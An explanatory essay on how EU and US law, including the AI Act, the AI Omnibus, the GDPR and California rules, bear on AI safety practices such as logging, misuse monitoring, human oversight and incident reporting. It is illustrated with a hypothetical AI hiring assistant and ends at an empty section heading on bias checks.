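# How Existing Laws Help or Hinder AI Safety Practices in Deployment

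## The safety practices and the laws that touch them

AI safety practices in deployment are the measures a company takes to keep an AI system from doing harm once people are using it. The company records what the system does, watches for abuse, makes sure a person can intervene, lets outsiders test the system, reports failures, and changes or withdraws the system when something goes wrong. Some of the law on these practices is new and specific to AI. Much of it is older law written for other purposes, such as privacy law, employment law, consumer protection and the rules of evidence. Old and new law often apply to the same files. A company may have to create a record under one statute and delete it under another, and a claimant's lawyer may request the record before it is deleted.

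### The practices

Most of the other practices depend on logging. A log is an automatic record of events in an AI system: who called it, when, which version answered, and sometimes the full text of the prompt and the output. A log without the text can still reveal a fault, such as a sudden rise in errors after an update, but finding out why the system gave a particular answer usually requires the text as well.

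Misuse monitoring means checking a system's use for signs of fraud, hacking or abuse. Typically, software scans prompts and outputs, and human reviewers look at what it flags. Monitoring is hard for customers who have bought zero data retention, a contract term that bars the company running the model from storing their prompts and outputs after answering.

Human oversight means that a person has enough information and authority to check the system's output, overrule it or switch the system off. Outside testing gives people who do not work for the company access to the system to look for failures. When they deliberately try to make it misbehave, this is usually called red-teaming.

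Incident reporting means telling an authority about a failure. The EU's term is "serious incident". Its definition, reproduced as amended in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, so a system that physically hurts nobody can still cause a serious incident by discriminating.

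Finally, a company can update, restrict or remove a system. EU law distinguishes a recall, which disables or takes back a system that customers already have, from a withdrawal, which stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

### Four ways a law can bear on a practice

A law can require a safety practice. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state. A law can also restrict a practice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids a company to keep job applicants' details in a log for longer than the purpose requires. Or a law may allow a practice but make it legally risky. If a firm tests its hiring software and finds that older applicants score lower, a rejected applicant may later use the written results as evidence in court.

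Finally, a law may permit a practice, and here the details matter more. Permission can be a safe harbour, which protects someone from liability if they meet stated conditions, or a legal ground for doing something the law otherwise forbids. For example, nobody can measure whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently without some data on ethnicity, and the GDPR generally prohibits the use of such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the EU's AI law, which creates an exception for finding and correcting bias. The bias check must be strictly necessary and impossible to do with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The company must pseudonymise the data, control and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

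An earlier version of the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new version also covers companies that use such systems, as well as other AI systems and models. The article allows these newly covered companies to look for bias but "does not create any obligation" to do so. Another condition bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data, which seems to make it hard to share the data with an outside tester.

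One provision can work in several of these ways at once. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a general image generator if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. The preamble to the amending regulation lists abuse detection among the possible safeguards, along with refusal training and content filters. It adds that a company which keeps control of its system, for instance through a website, could track and report misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". So the ban pushes image-generator companies towards monitoring their users, and the GDPR limits how they do so. The preamble also accepts red-teaming for child abuse material where national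 law recognises a defence for it, so a test that is lawful in one member state may be unlawful in another.

### Providers and deployers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI, and it places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

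A company's role depends on what it does with a particular system, so one company can be both a provider and a deployer. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and uses it on its customers is both the provider and the deployer of that system. A software company may be the provider of the systems it supplies to clients and the deployer of the assistant its staff use. Under the Act, a company that builds a system around a model is a downstream provider, whether the model is its own or someone else's.

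A buyer's legal role can also change after the purchase. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps six categories of actor in the Act and how one becomes another. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or starts using a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. An office that buys a general chatbot to draft letters and then uses it to rank job applicants may have taken on a provider's duties without building anything.

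### The AI Act's structure and its dates

According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is a trained component that can perform a wide range of tasks. People use the model as part of a system, which also includes its instructions, interface and connections to other software.

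The Act's rules for AI systems ban a few practices, impose heavy duties on high-risk systems, require some transparency towards users of certain others, and leave the rest mostly unregulated. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may serve one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing; lawyers call these stand-alone systems. Or it may be a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one.

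Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give downstream providers the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. The Act classes the most capable models as general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

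These model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems were to start that same day, and those on high-risk systems in regulated products on 2 August 2027. The regulation that brought in Article 4a, generally called the AI Omnibus, postponed both dates, by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and twelve for those in products, according to the law firm Cooley. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late, as were many of the national authorities.

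| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring; duty to support AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people they are dealing with an AI system and to label deepfakes; the AI Office's enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
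| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system placed on the market before its compliance date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. This grace period applies to the type and model, so if a vendor lawfully sold one unit before that date, later units of the same design are exempt too.

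Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real. She argues that the duties on high-risk systems were already excessive and that the EU has only postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the law as a pause, since so much of the Act already applies. Both points seem right. For a deployer of a high-risk system, the central duties on logs and oversight are enacted law and will apply from a fixed date, but no authority can enforce them yet.

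### Personal data

The GDPR matters at every step because most logs contain personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Examples include a name, an account number or a prompt that describes somebody's illness. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller. It carries most of the duties, including the duty to have a lawful basis, which must be one of six grounds listed in the GDPR. A processor handles the data for the controller, on its instructions. These roles do not correspond exactly to those in the AI Act. A deployer will usually be the controller for the data it feeds into a system, and the company running the model will often be its processor. If that company also stores prompts to detect misuse for its own purposes, it is likely to be a controller for that use of the data.

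The AI Act also does not override the GDPR. Under Article 2(7), as amended by the Omnibus, EU data protection law applies to any personal data that a company processes in connection with its rights and duties under the Act, with narrow exceptions such as the one for bias checks. A company that keeps a log because the AI Act requires it must still comply with the GDPR for any personal data in the log.

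### The United States

The United States has no general federal statute on AI. Companies there face state AI laws, such as SB 53, and many laws that apply to AI but aren't specific to it. Federal sector rules govern health records, credit reports and discrimination in hiring. The Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive conduct, including false claims about a product's safety. Tort law lets injured people sue for negligence or over a defective product.

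Federal politicians have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans in Congress were circulating language in November 2025 that would block states from enforcing them. The following month, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal move of this kind since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Its argument is strong for executive orders, because an order directs federal officials, while displacing a state statute takes an act of Congress, an agency rule authorized by one, or a conflict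 with the Constitution.

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a statute that sets aside the states' AI laws as a body, so a company has to treat SB 53 as binding. A June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three major proposals are now before Congress, including a revised bill from Trahan, and none would override stronger state laws, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*,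 points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, does not change that position because its commitments are voluntary. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's word for all AI.) A company that advertised these commitments and then ignored them might still face a deception claim under consumer protection law.

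### A worked example: screening job applications

A hypothetical firm with offices in Germany and California receives 10,000 job applications a month. An AI assistant compares each CV with the job description, scores the applicant and ranks applicants by score for a recruiter, who can ignore the ranking. The firm bought the assistant from a software vendor, which built it on another company's general-purpose model and sells it under the vendor's name.

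Under the AI Act, the model company is the provider of a general-purpose model, the vendor is the provider of the assistant, and the firm is a deployer. If the firm's own engineers had built the assistant on the same model, the firm would be both provider and deployer. Because the vendor and the model company are separate businesses, a national authority would ordinarily supervise the assistant. The AI Office supervises such systems instead when the same company or group makes both the model and the system.

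The firm is a deployer of a high-risk system because Annex III lists systems for recruiting or selecting people. In an example published by the European Commission, a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters is high-risk even though they may override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their choice. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* likewise concludes from the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 that human involvement alone does not change the classification for employers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. But the example is so close to the firm's own set-up that it would be rash to rely on the objection that a human makes the decision.

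Some hiring tools fall outside the high-risk duties. The Commission's examples are software that only schedules interviews, software that checks a professional licence against an official register, and software that sorts the contents of CVs into a database for recruiters to search. The firm could restrict its assistant to such tasks, but it would lose the ranking it bought the assistant for. The exceptions also do not apply to any system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, and scoring applicants on their CVs is hard to describe as anything other than profiling.

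Moving the work to the Californian office would not help with the German applications, because a US company that uses an AI tool to assess candidates in the EU may fall directly under the Act (Faegre Drinker, 2026). For the applications in California, the firm must also follow federal and state discrimination law and, if it is large enough, the state's privacy statute. SB 53 may bind the model company, but it does not bind the firm.

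The firm's main duties under the AI Act start on 2 December 2027. They may start later if the assistant is on the market before that date and the vendor doesn't significantly change its design, but the design is unlikely to stay the same for long because the underlying model will probably be out of date within a year. The GDPR already applies in full. The firm is the controller for the German applications, so it is responsible for every CV, score and recruiter's note in a log, all of which are personal data.

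## What records the law requires

The AI Act sets out the logging duty for high-risk systems in three articles. Article 12 governs how the provider builds the system, Article 19 the logs the provider keeps, and Article 26(6) the logs the deployer keeps. None of them covers general-purpose models as such, so in the hiring example they bind the vendor and the firm but not the company whose model the system is built on.

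### The ability to record

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. A system must be able to record events relevant to identifying a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or a change so large that the original assessment no longer covers the system. It must also be able to record what the provider needs to follow its performance after sale and what the deployer needs to monitor it in use. These records must make the system's operation traceable to a level "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system.

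Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a watchlist. These systems must at least be able to record:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

These minimum records help a person whom the system has wrongly matched. They are much less useful for measuring how often the system misses someone, because the law does not require the provider to record the input from searches that found no match.

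### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same duty for deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is therefore a default that other law can lengthen or shorten.

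Control of the logs depends mostly on where the software runs. If the vendor hosts the hiring assistant, the vendor probably controls the detailed logs and the firm controls only what it can export. The recruiter's final decision may be stored in a separate recruitment database outside the AI system. Both companies could then comply without either having a complete record of any one application. Their contract needs to settle who keeps which records and how the firm gets access to the vendor's.

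Neither article sets a starting point for the six months. If the period runs from each event, a firm that takes eight months to fill a post could delete an applicant's score before anyone makes the final decision. That would hardly suit the purpose of a hiring system, so it is safer to count from the end of the recruitment. Six months is also too short to reveal slow changes. To check whether scores for older applicants have drifted over two years, a firm has to keep summary statistics for longer than the law requires it to keep the log.

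The European Union's AI Omnibus changed when these duties apply but not their wording. It also allows some exceptions for AI in regulated products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit Articles 12 and 19, but not Article 26. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. The provisions to be carried over include Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so a factory running an AI-controlled machine would apparently have no duty under the AI Act to keep the machine's logs.

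For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus added a power to order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance. The provision sets no maximum retention period. A company under such an order can't rely on its normal deletion schedule.

### What the text leaves open

Outside biometrics, Article 12 does not name any specific events that a system must record. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, advises deciding what to record based on the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. This reading is sensible, but two vendors with similar products could draw up quite different lists, and an authority might accept both.

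The most expensive uncertainty is whether the log must contain prompts and outputs. One argument that it need not is that the list for biometric systems expressly mentions input data, which suggests that legislators chose not to require it elsewhere. But the general duty is to make the system's functioning traceable, and it is hard to explain why one applicant scored 41 and another 78 without the prompts and outputs.

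The law probably requires the hiring assistant's vendor to make the input and output recoverable, but not to copy them into every log entry. An entry could hold the score and a reference to the exact version of the CV, which the firm stores elsewhere. This works only if the CV and the log entry are kept for the same period. It is harder to do with a general chatbot used for a high-risk purpose, because the conversation may exist only in the log.

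### The standards

Technical standards are supposed to settle such details. If a provider follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Two logging standards are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI systems in general, and EN 18229-1 is a European one written to fit the AI Act.

Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft by June 2026 and that the European one was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on it. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the European edition of the international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gave a publication date of June 2027, less than six months before the first high-risk duties begin. The Commission's guidance on monitoring after sale,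 which will affect what logs need to contain, is due by 2 September 2027. A vendor that waits for both that edition and the guidance will have about three months to change its product before the duties begin.

The November 2025 draft of the international standard uses risk to determine which events a system detects and logs. It groups the triggers for logging into ordinary operation (such as a software error or a user request), automated monitoring (such as a bias alarm or a drop in the model's accuracy), and human oversight. The provider's documentation must justify the choice of events, the accuracy of timestamps and any limits set for privacy, and must state what happens when the log's memory is full. The draft states that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", which is a good reason to revise the list of events after launch.

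The draft standard leaves much to the provider, according to a clause-by-clause summary in *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE. It requires error details, the steps taken to handle an error, and context such as timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. It does not impose a fixed structure of fields, and it lists inputs, outputs and decisions only as things a log *can* include. The standard will therefore probably give vendors a defensible method for choosing which events to log, but it is unlikely to settle whether they must store prompts.

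### Record-keeping duties outside the AI Act

California has a more concrete rule for hiring. Under regulations of the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, employers must keep applications, selection criteria and automated-decision system data for four years. The data include the system's inputs and outputs. The four years run from when the record is made or the personnel action is taken, whichever is later, which avoids the AI Act's uncertainty about the starting point.

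For the firm's Californian applications, this probably covers both the CV text sent to the assistant and the score it returned. But the rule is about preserving records, so it doesn't clearly oblige the employer to start recording which model version produced a score if the assistant never did. The AI Act, by contrast, requires a system that can create records, but it specifies little about their content and allows most of them to be deleted after six months.

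Financial law can be stricter about how records are kept. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to keep copies of communications relating to their business for at least three years. If a broker's AI assistant writes to a client about an investment, the broker must therefore keep the message itself. The storage system must either prevent anyone from altering or erasing the record, or keep an audit trail from which the original can be re-created. In the EU, financial institutions that must keep documentation under financial services law include their AI Act logs in it.

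The main US medical rule is closer to Article 12 in how general it is. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to have mechanisms that "record and examine" activity in systems holding electronic health information, but it does not list the events to record or set a specific retention period for the raw logs. The duty to examine is still valuable, because a hospital that collects perfect access logs but never looks at them is in breach.

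### Designing a log that people can use

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log structure for AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions with software tools. Each event has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the safety rules that checked it, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed as a result, the information the agent used, the versions of the code, and any delegation from another agent. The structure leaves out the model's written reasoning because the reasoning varies in form between models, it can expose private information, and some providers' contracts forbid customers to log it.

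In searches for particular events, queries on the structured fields returned only relevant results. A text search for decisions by safety rules had a precision of 0.013, so only about one result in 77 was relevant. An investigator with a deadline would struggle to search a free-text log this way. The tests used artificial workloads, and real logs may be easier or harder to search.

The hiring log should contain the most specific version identifier the model company supplies, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. It should also record the versions of the vendor's instructions to the model, the job description and settings such as the degree of randomness. Without these records, nobody can tell whether two applicants got different scores because their CVs differed or because the vendor updated the assistant between the two assessments. Version records also serve Article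 12's purpose of detecting substantial modifications.

Every output from the assistant needs an identifier, and the record of the recruiter's decision should include the identifier of the output the recruiter saw. Matching outputs to decisions later by name and time is unreliable, particularly if the assistant scored the same applicant twice.

*Tamper evidence.* Article 12 does not mention protection against tampering, although Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, include tamper-evident logs among their checks for human oversight. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of some data, and any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

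*entry(n) = event(n) + hash of entry(n − 1)*

If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. An insider with control of the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so someone else must hold a copy of a recent hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a blockchain for $2.30 per 100,000 events. Their full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history in their tests. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and the hiring firm probably needs nothing more. The firm can also delete a CV without breaking the chain if the chain contains only hashes and the CVs are stored elsewhere.

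A hash chain protects only the data recorded in it. If a recruiter downloads twenty CVs and rejects the applicants by e-mail, the record will be badly incomplete even though the chain is intact.

The draft international standard requires timestamps accurate enough for the type of event, and recommends that entries follow the order of events where feasible. If the vendor's clock runs 40 seconds ahead of the firm's, a recruiter who rejects an applicant 15 seconds after seeing a score will appear to have decided before the score existed. Synchronising both systems to a common time source, or passing a sequence number along with the application, prevents this.

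### Whether a compliant log can show that oversight was possible

A system can meet Article 12 and still produce a log that lacks the information an investigator most wants. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues this for yes-or-no findings about specific events, such as whether a human was able to intervene. According to the paper, a record can support such a finding only if it includes the relation on which the answer depends and labels that connect the events to the legal category. For intervention, the relation is between the decision and a person who had the authority and enough time to stop it. A bare log shows that an action ran, when it ran and whether the software permitted it, but not who had the authority to stop it or how much time they had.

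Janssen's argument is partly true by definition, because he assumes a log without the necessary information and then shows that the information is missing. He accepts that his criterion would be trivial if companies' logs already contained that information. He has designed an experiment in which three expert panels would try to answer the same questions from progressively richer records, but he has not reported results.

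His claim is also too strong at the extremes. If a bare log shows that the assistant produced a score and sent the rejection 200 milliseconds later, the timestamps alone are enough to rule out human review in between. The claim does hold for the large middle ground, where half an hour passes between score and rejection and someone may or may not have been in a position to act.

Records outside the log, such as staff rotas, access permissions and training records, can supply the missing evidence of who had authority on a given day. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often lack this evidence. They point to an organisational chart when they need a record of the named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and the conditions under which the reviewer must step in. The practical lesson from Janssen is that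 firms must keep these records for as long as the log and use the same identifiers in both. If a firm overwrites its permissions table each month, for example, the table will not show who could reject an applicant last spring.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, goes further. It argues that where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor handovers. Recording roles and handovers is good design practice, but it is doubtful that the law requires it. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verify results only for remote biometric identification, and Janssen accepts that a basic log may satisfy at least part of the recording duty. A firm that cannot show who was able to intervene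 is more likely to have trouble with Article 14, which requires effective human oversight.

### The log for one job application

The hiring firm could use a structure like the one below. Not every event needs every field. For example, receiving a CV involves no score.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Application and event numbers | A-4817, event 5 | Which entries belong together |
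| Time and time zone | 09:40:12, UTC | The order of events |
| Event type | Received, scored, displayed, opened, advanced, rejected | What happened |
| Person or rule that acted | Recruiter 17, or automatic rule 4 | Whether a human made the decision |
| Versions | Model, instructions, settings, job description | Whether the system changed between applicants |
| Input reference | Hash and storage location of the CV text | Exactly what the assistant assessed |
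| Output and its number | Score 41, rank 412 of 600, output 9920 | What the assistant produced |
| Display | Page 9 of the ranked list, not opened | What the recruiter had a chance to see |
| Authority | Recruiter 17 could advance any applicant | Whether the recruiter could overrule the ranking |
| Decision, reason and output number | Rejected, lacks licence, output 9920 | How the decision relates to the score |
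| Previous hash | Fingerprint of the preceding entry | Whether anyone has altered the log |

The logs need little storage. Assuming six events per application, one kilobyte per event leaves room for the 512 bytes that Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system adds to each. The complete prompt, including the CV text, is assumed to take another 20 kilobytes, and the output four. That makes 30 kilobytes per application, or 300 megabytes a month for 10,000 applications. Six months of logs would take up 1.8 gigabytes. Even if every applicant were Californian, four years of logs would take up 14.4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy law and the work of managing access limit what the firm keeps.

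Suppose the firm had logged only the time, the applicant, the score and the status. The entries for one woman read "09:02, score 41" and "09:40, rejected". She complains, and an investigator wants to know whether a recruiter could have advanced her application. At least three explanations are consistent with those entries. A recruiter may have read her CV and agreed with the score, or closed all the applications below the first page of the ranking without opening them. The software may also have applied a cut-off at 50 without a recruiter's involvement.

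With the fuller log, an investigator can tell these cases apart. If it shows that recruiter 17 rejected the candidate, had permission to advance her, and never opened her CV, the investigator can conclude that the recruiter could technically have intervened and that no one reviewed the CV in the system. That finding is awkward for the firm, but the firm also learns what to fix.

### How record-keeping changes the work it records

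Detailed logs also affect the people they record. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about keeping records of algorithmic systems. It found tensions between what organisations wanted from records internally and what outside bodies required, and found that employees resisted the practices imposed on them. The paper uses "accountability capture" to describe how an organisation rearranges its work to produce the records, which then changes how people behave. A survey can show that practitioners encounter these effects, but it can't measure how much a given log changes a given decision.

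Recruiters at the hiring firm who know that the log records whether they opened a CV may open every CV without reading any. If the form demands a reason for each rejection, they may paste the same sentence into every form. The log would then look like evidence of careful review. A better check is for a second recruiter to assess a sample of rejected applicants without seeing the applicants' scores, because recruiters can't improve the result of that check just by opening more files.

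If the German office has a works council, the elected body that represents employees, German law also gives the council a say over technical systems capable of monitoring staff behaviour or performance. A log of what each recruiter opened, when, and what they decided is very likely such a system. The firm will have to get the council's agreement before switching it on, and the council may well insist that managers not use it to rate individual recruiters. That restriction could make the log more reliable, because recruiters would have less reason to change how they work to look good in it.

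## Keeping personal data in logs lawfully

The hiring log consists almost entirely of personal data. It records what an applicant wrote, how the assistant scored it and what a particular recruiter did next. Before the firm turns the log on, the GDPR requires it to decide its legal basis for keeping the data, the purpose, how much detail to record and how long to keep it. The legal basis comes first because it also affects whether an applicant can later tell the firm to stop processing their data.

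### Choosing a lawful basis

Only two of the six lawful bases usually suit a safety log. Consent is a poor choice, because an applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse, and anyone who agrees may change their mind and leave a gap in the record. Another basis covers steps that a person requests before signing a contract. It supports assessing the application, but a log for finding faults in the software goes beyond what the applicant asked for. That leaves legal obligation and legitimate interests. (Public authorities can't use legitimate interests for their official tasks, and would normally rely on the separate basis for public tasks.)

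A legal obligation must come from EU or national law, and the controller must be subject to it. The law need not list the exact data. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, places a similarly general duty on platforms to protect minors. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepts in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that this duty can count as a legal obligation, provided the platform shows that its use of the data is necessary and proportionate. But the EDPB says platforms should not permanently store a user's age based on that duty alone.

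Once the AI Act's logging articles apply, they should, by analogy, support keeping scores, times and version numbers. They are a weaker basis for keeping every prompt in full, because the Act does not clearly require it.

### Why "legal obligation" does not work yet

The logging duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. The wording of the GDPR suggests that a company cannot rely on them before then, because a controller that does not yet have to keep a log is not "subject to" a duty to keep one. A company could still argue that it may rely on them now, because they are enacted law with a fixed date and a logging system takes time to build and test.

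The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), offers some support for the strict reading. Its preamble explains that the permission to use sensitive data for bias checks should apply early so that providers can prepare for the high-risk duties. Legislators gave no such early permission for logs. The comparison is not conclusive, because companies can rely on legitimate interests for ordinary personal data but have no equivalent for sensitive data. Still, a firm that cites the AI Act as its legal obligation in 2026 is probably using the wrong legal basis.

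If the grace period for older systems covers a firm's assistant, the firm must continue to rely on legitimate interests even after December 2027. Its privacy notice should name the basis that applies at the time.

This does not prevent a company from keeping safety logs early. A consultation report (EDPB, 2026) records support for the EDPB's view that legitimate interests can cover a platform's voluntary searches for illegal content. Voluntary logging to find faults in a hiring tool is comparable.

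### The three-step test

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November, describe the three conditions for relying on legitimate interests. The company must meet all three and should document its assessment before it starts processing the data.

1. *The interest.* It must be lawful, clearly articulated and real at present. "AI safety" is too vague. "Finding out whether software updates change applicants' scores, and answering complaints about individual scores" is specific enough to test.
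2. *Necessity.* The company must ask whether less intrusive means would reasonably work just as well. The score and the model version pass easily. A photograph does not if the assistant never sees it. The CV text passes if the firm needs it to reproduce a score, but one copy is enough.
3. *The balance.* The applicant's interests and rights must not override the firm's interest. The firm has to consider the effect on applicants, what they would reasonably expect and what safeguards it has added.

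Applicants probably expect an employer to keep their application while it decides, and for a while afterwards in case of a dispute. They would not expect the vendor's engineers to browse it, or a recruiter to look up an old score when they apply again a year later. Blocking both uses strengthens the firm's case for keeping the log. Monitoring message content needs particular care. According to National Law Review's summary of the 2024 draft of these guidelines, the EDPB warned that some security measures involve extensive analysis of communications, which affects the balance.

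Most controllers failed to meet the third condition in a set of cases the EDPB reviewed, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Some had not made any assessment before they started processing the data. Cases that reach a regulator are not a representative sample of all companies, but missing paperwork is easy to avoid.

When a firm relies on legitimate interests, an applicant can object on grounds relating to their own situation. The firm must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds or needs the data for a legal claim. People have no such right when the basis is a legal obligation. Until December 2027, German applicants can therefore in principle ask to be left out of the log. A firm is in a better position to refuse if it has already written down why gaps in the log would hide discrimination.

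### Reusing safety logs for training

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company that collected data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Under the GDPR, compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards.

Suppose the firm finds from the log that the assistant marks down CVs with a gap for parental leave. Rerunning the affected CVs through the repaired version is part of the purpose for which the firm kept them. Giving the vendor all 10,000 monthly applications to train its next ranking model is much harder to justify, because most of them have nothing to do with the fault and the applicants sent their CVs to the firm, not the vendor. If the vendor trains on them for its own purposes, it becomes a controller and needs its own lawful basis, and the firm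 needs a lawful basis for sharing the data.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) apply the same three-step test to training data collected from websites. They suggest considering synthetic data first, filtering out some categories of data before collection, and pseudonymising or replacing personal data afterwards. CVs sent privately to an employer are harder to justify as training data than public web pages. Training also makes deletion difficult, because a model may retain details from a CV after the firm has erased the log. The simplest solution is a contract that bars the vendor from training on the logs and requires separate written approval for any repair that needs them.

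### How much to record

Personal data in a log must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". The adequacy requirement matters too, though people quote it less often than the limit. A log that records applicants' names and scores but not the system's version number is probably not adequate for finding faults, and adding the version number reveals almost nothing more about anyone.

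Under the storage limitation rule, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose for using the data requires. After that, it can still keep statistics that no longer identify anyone.

### Sensitive data in CVs

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data revealing matters such as ethnic origin, religion, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation, unless one of its exceptions applies. CVs often contain such details, for example that an applicant chaired a union branch or worked for a church. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 can also cover data from which someone could deduce these details indirectly, such as a partner's name, which can reveal sexual orientation.

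The firm therefore needs an Article 9 exception as well as a lawful basis, and no exception matches the legitimate interests basis. One exception covers legal claims, which helps justify keeping the CV of a rejected applicant who may sue. Another covers employment law duties, such as those towards disabled applicants. Neither clearly covers keeping the same text to debug software. This is a serious gap for safety logging, and it is worse for general chatbots because their users may type anything.

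A filter can remove some sensitive details, but it has to run before the assistant reads the CV. If the assistant scores the full text and the firm removes "union branch chair" only from the log, an investigator can't see what may have influenced the score. Filters also miss some sensitive details, so the firm should treat the remaining text as potentially sensitive.

### The exception for bias checks

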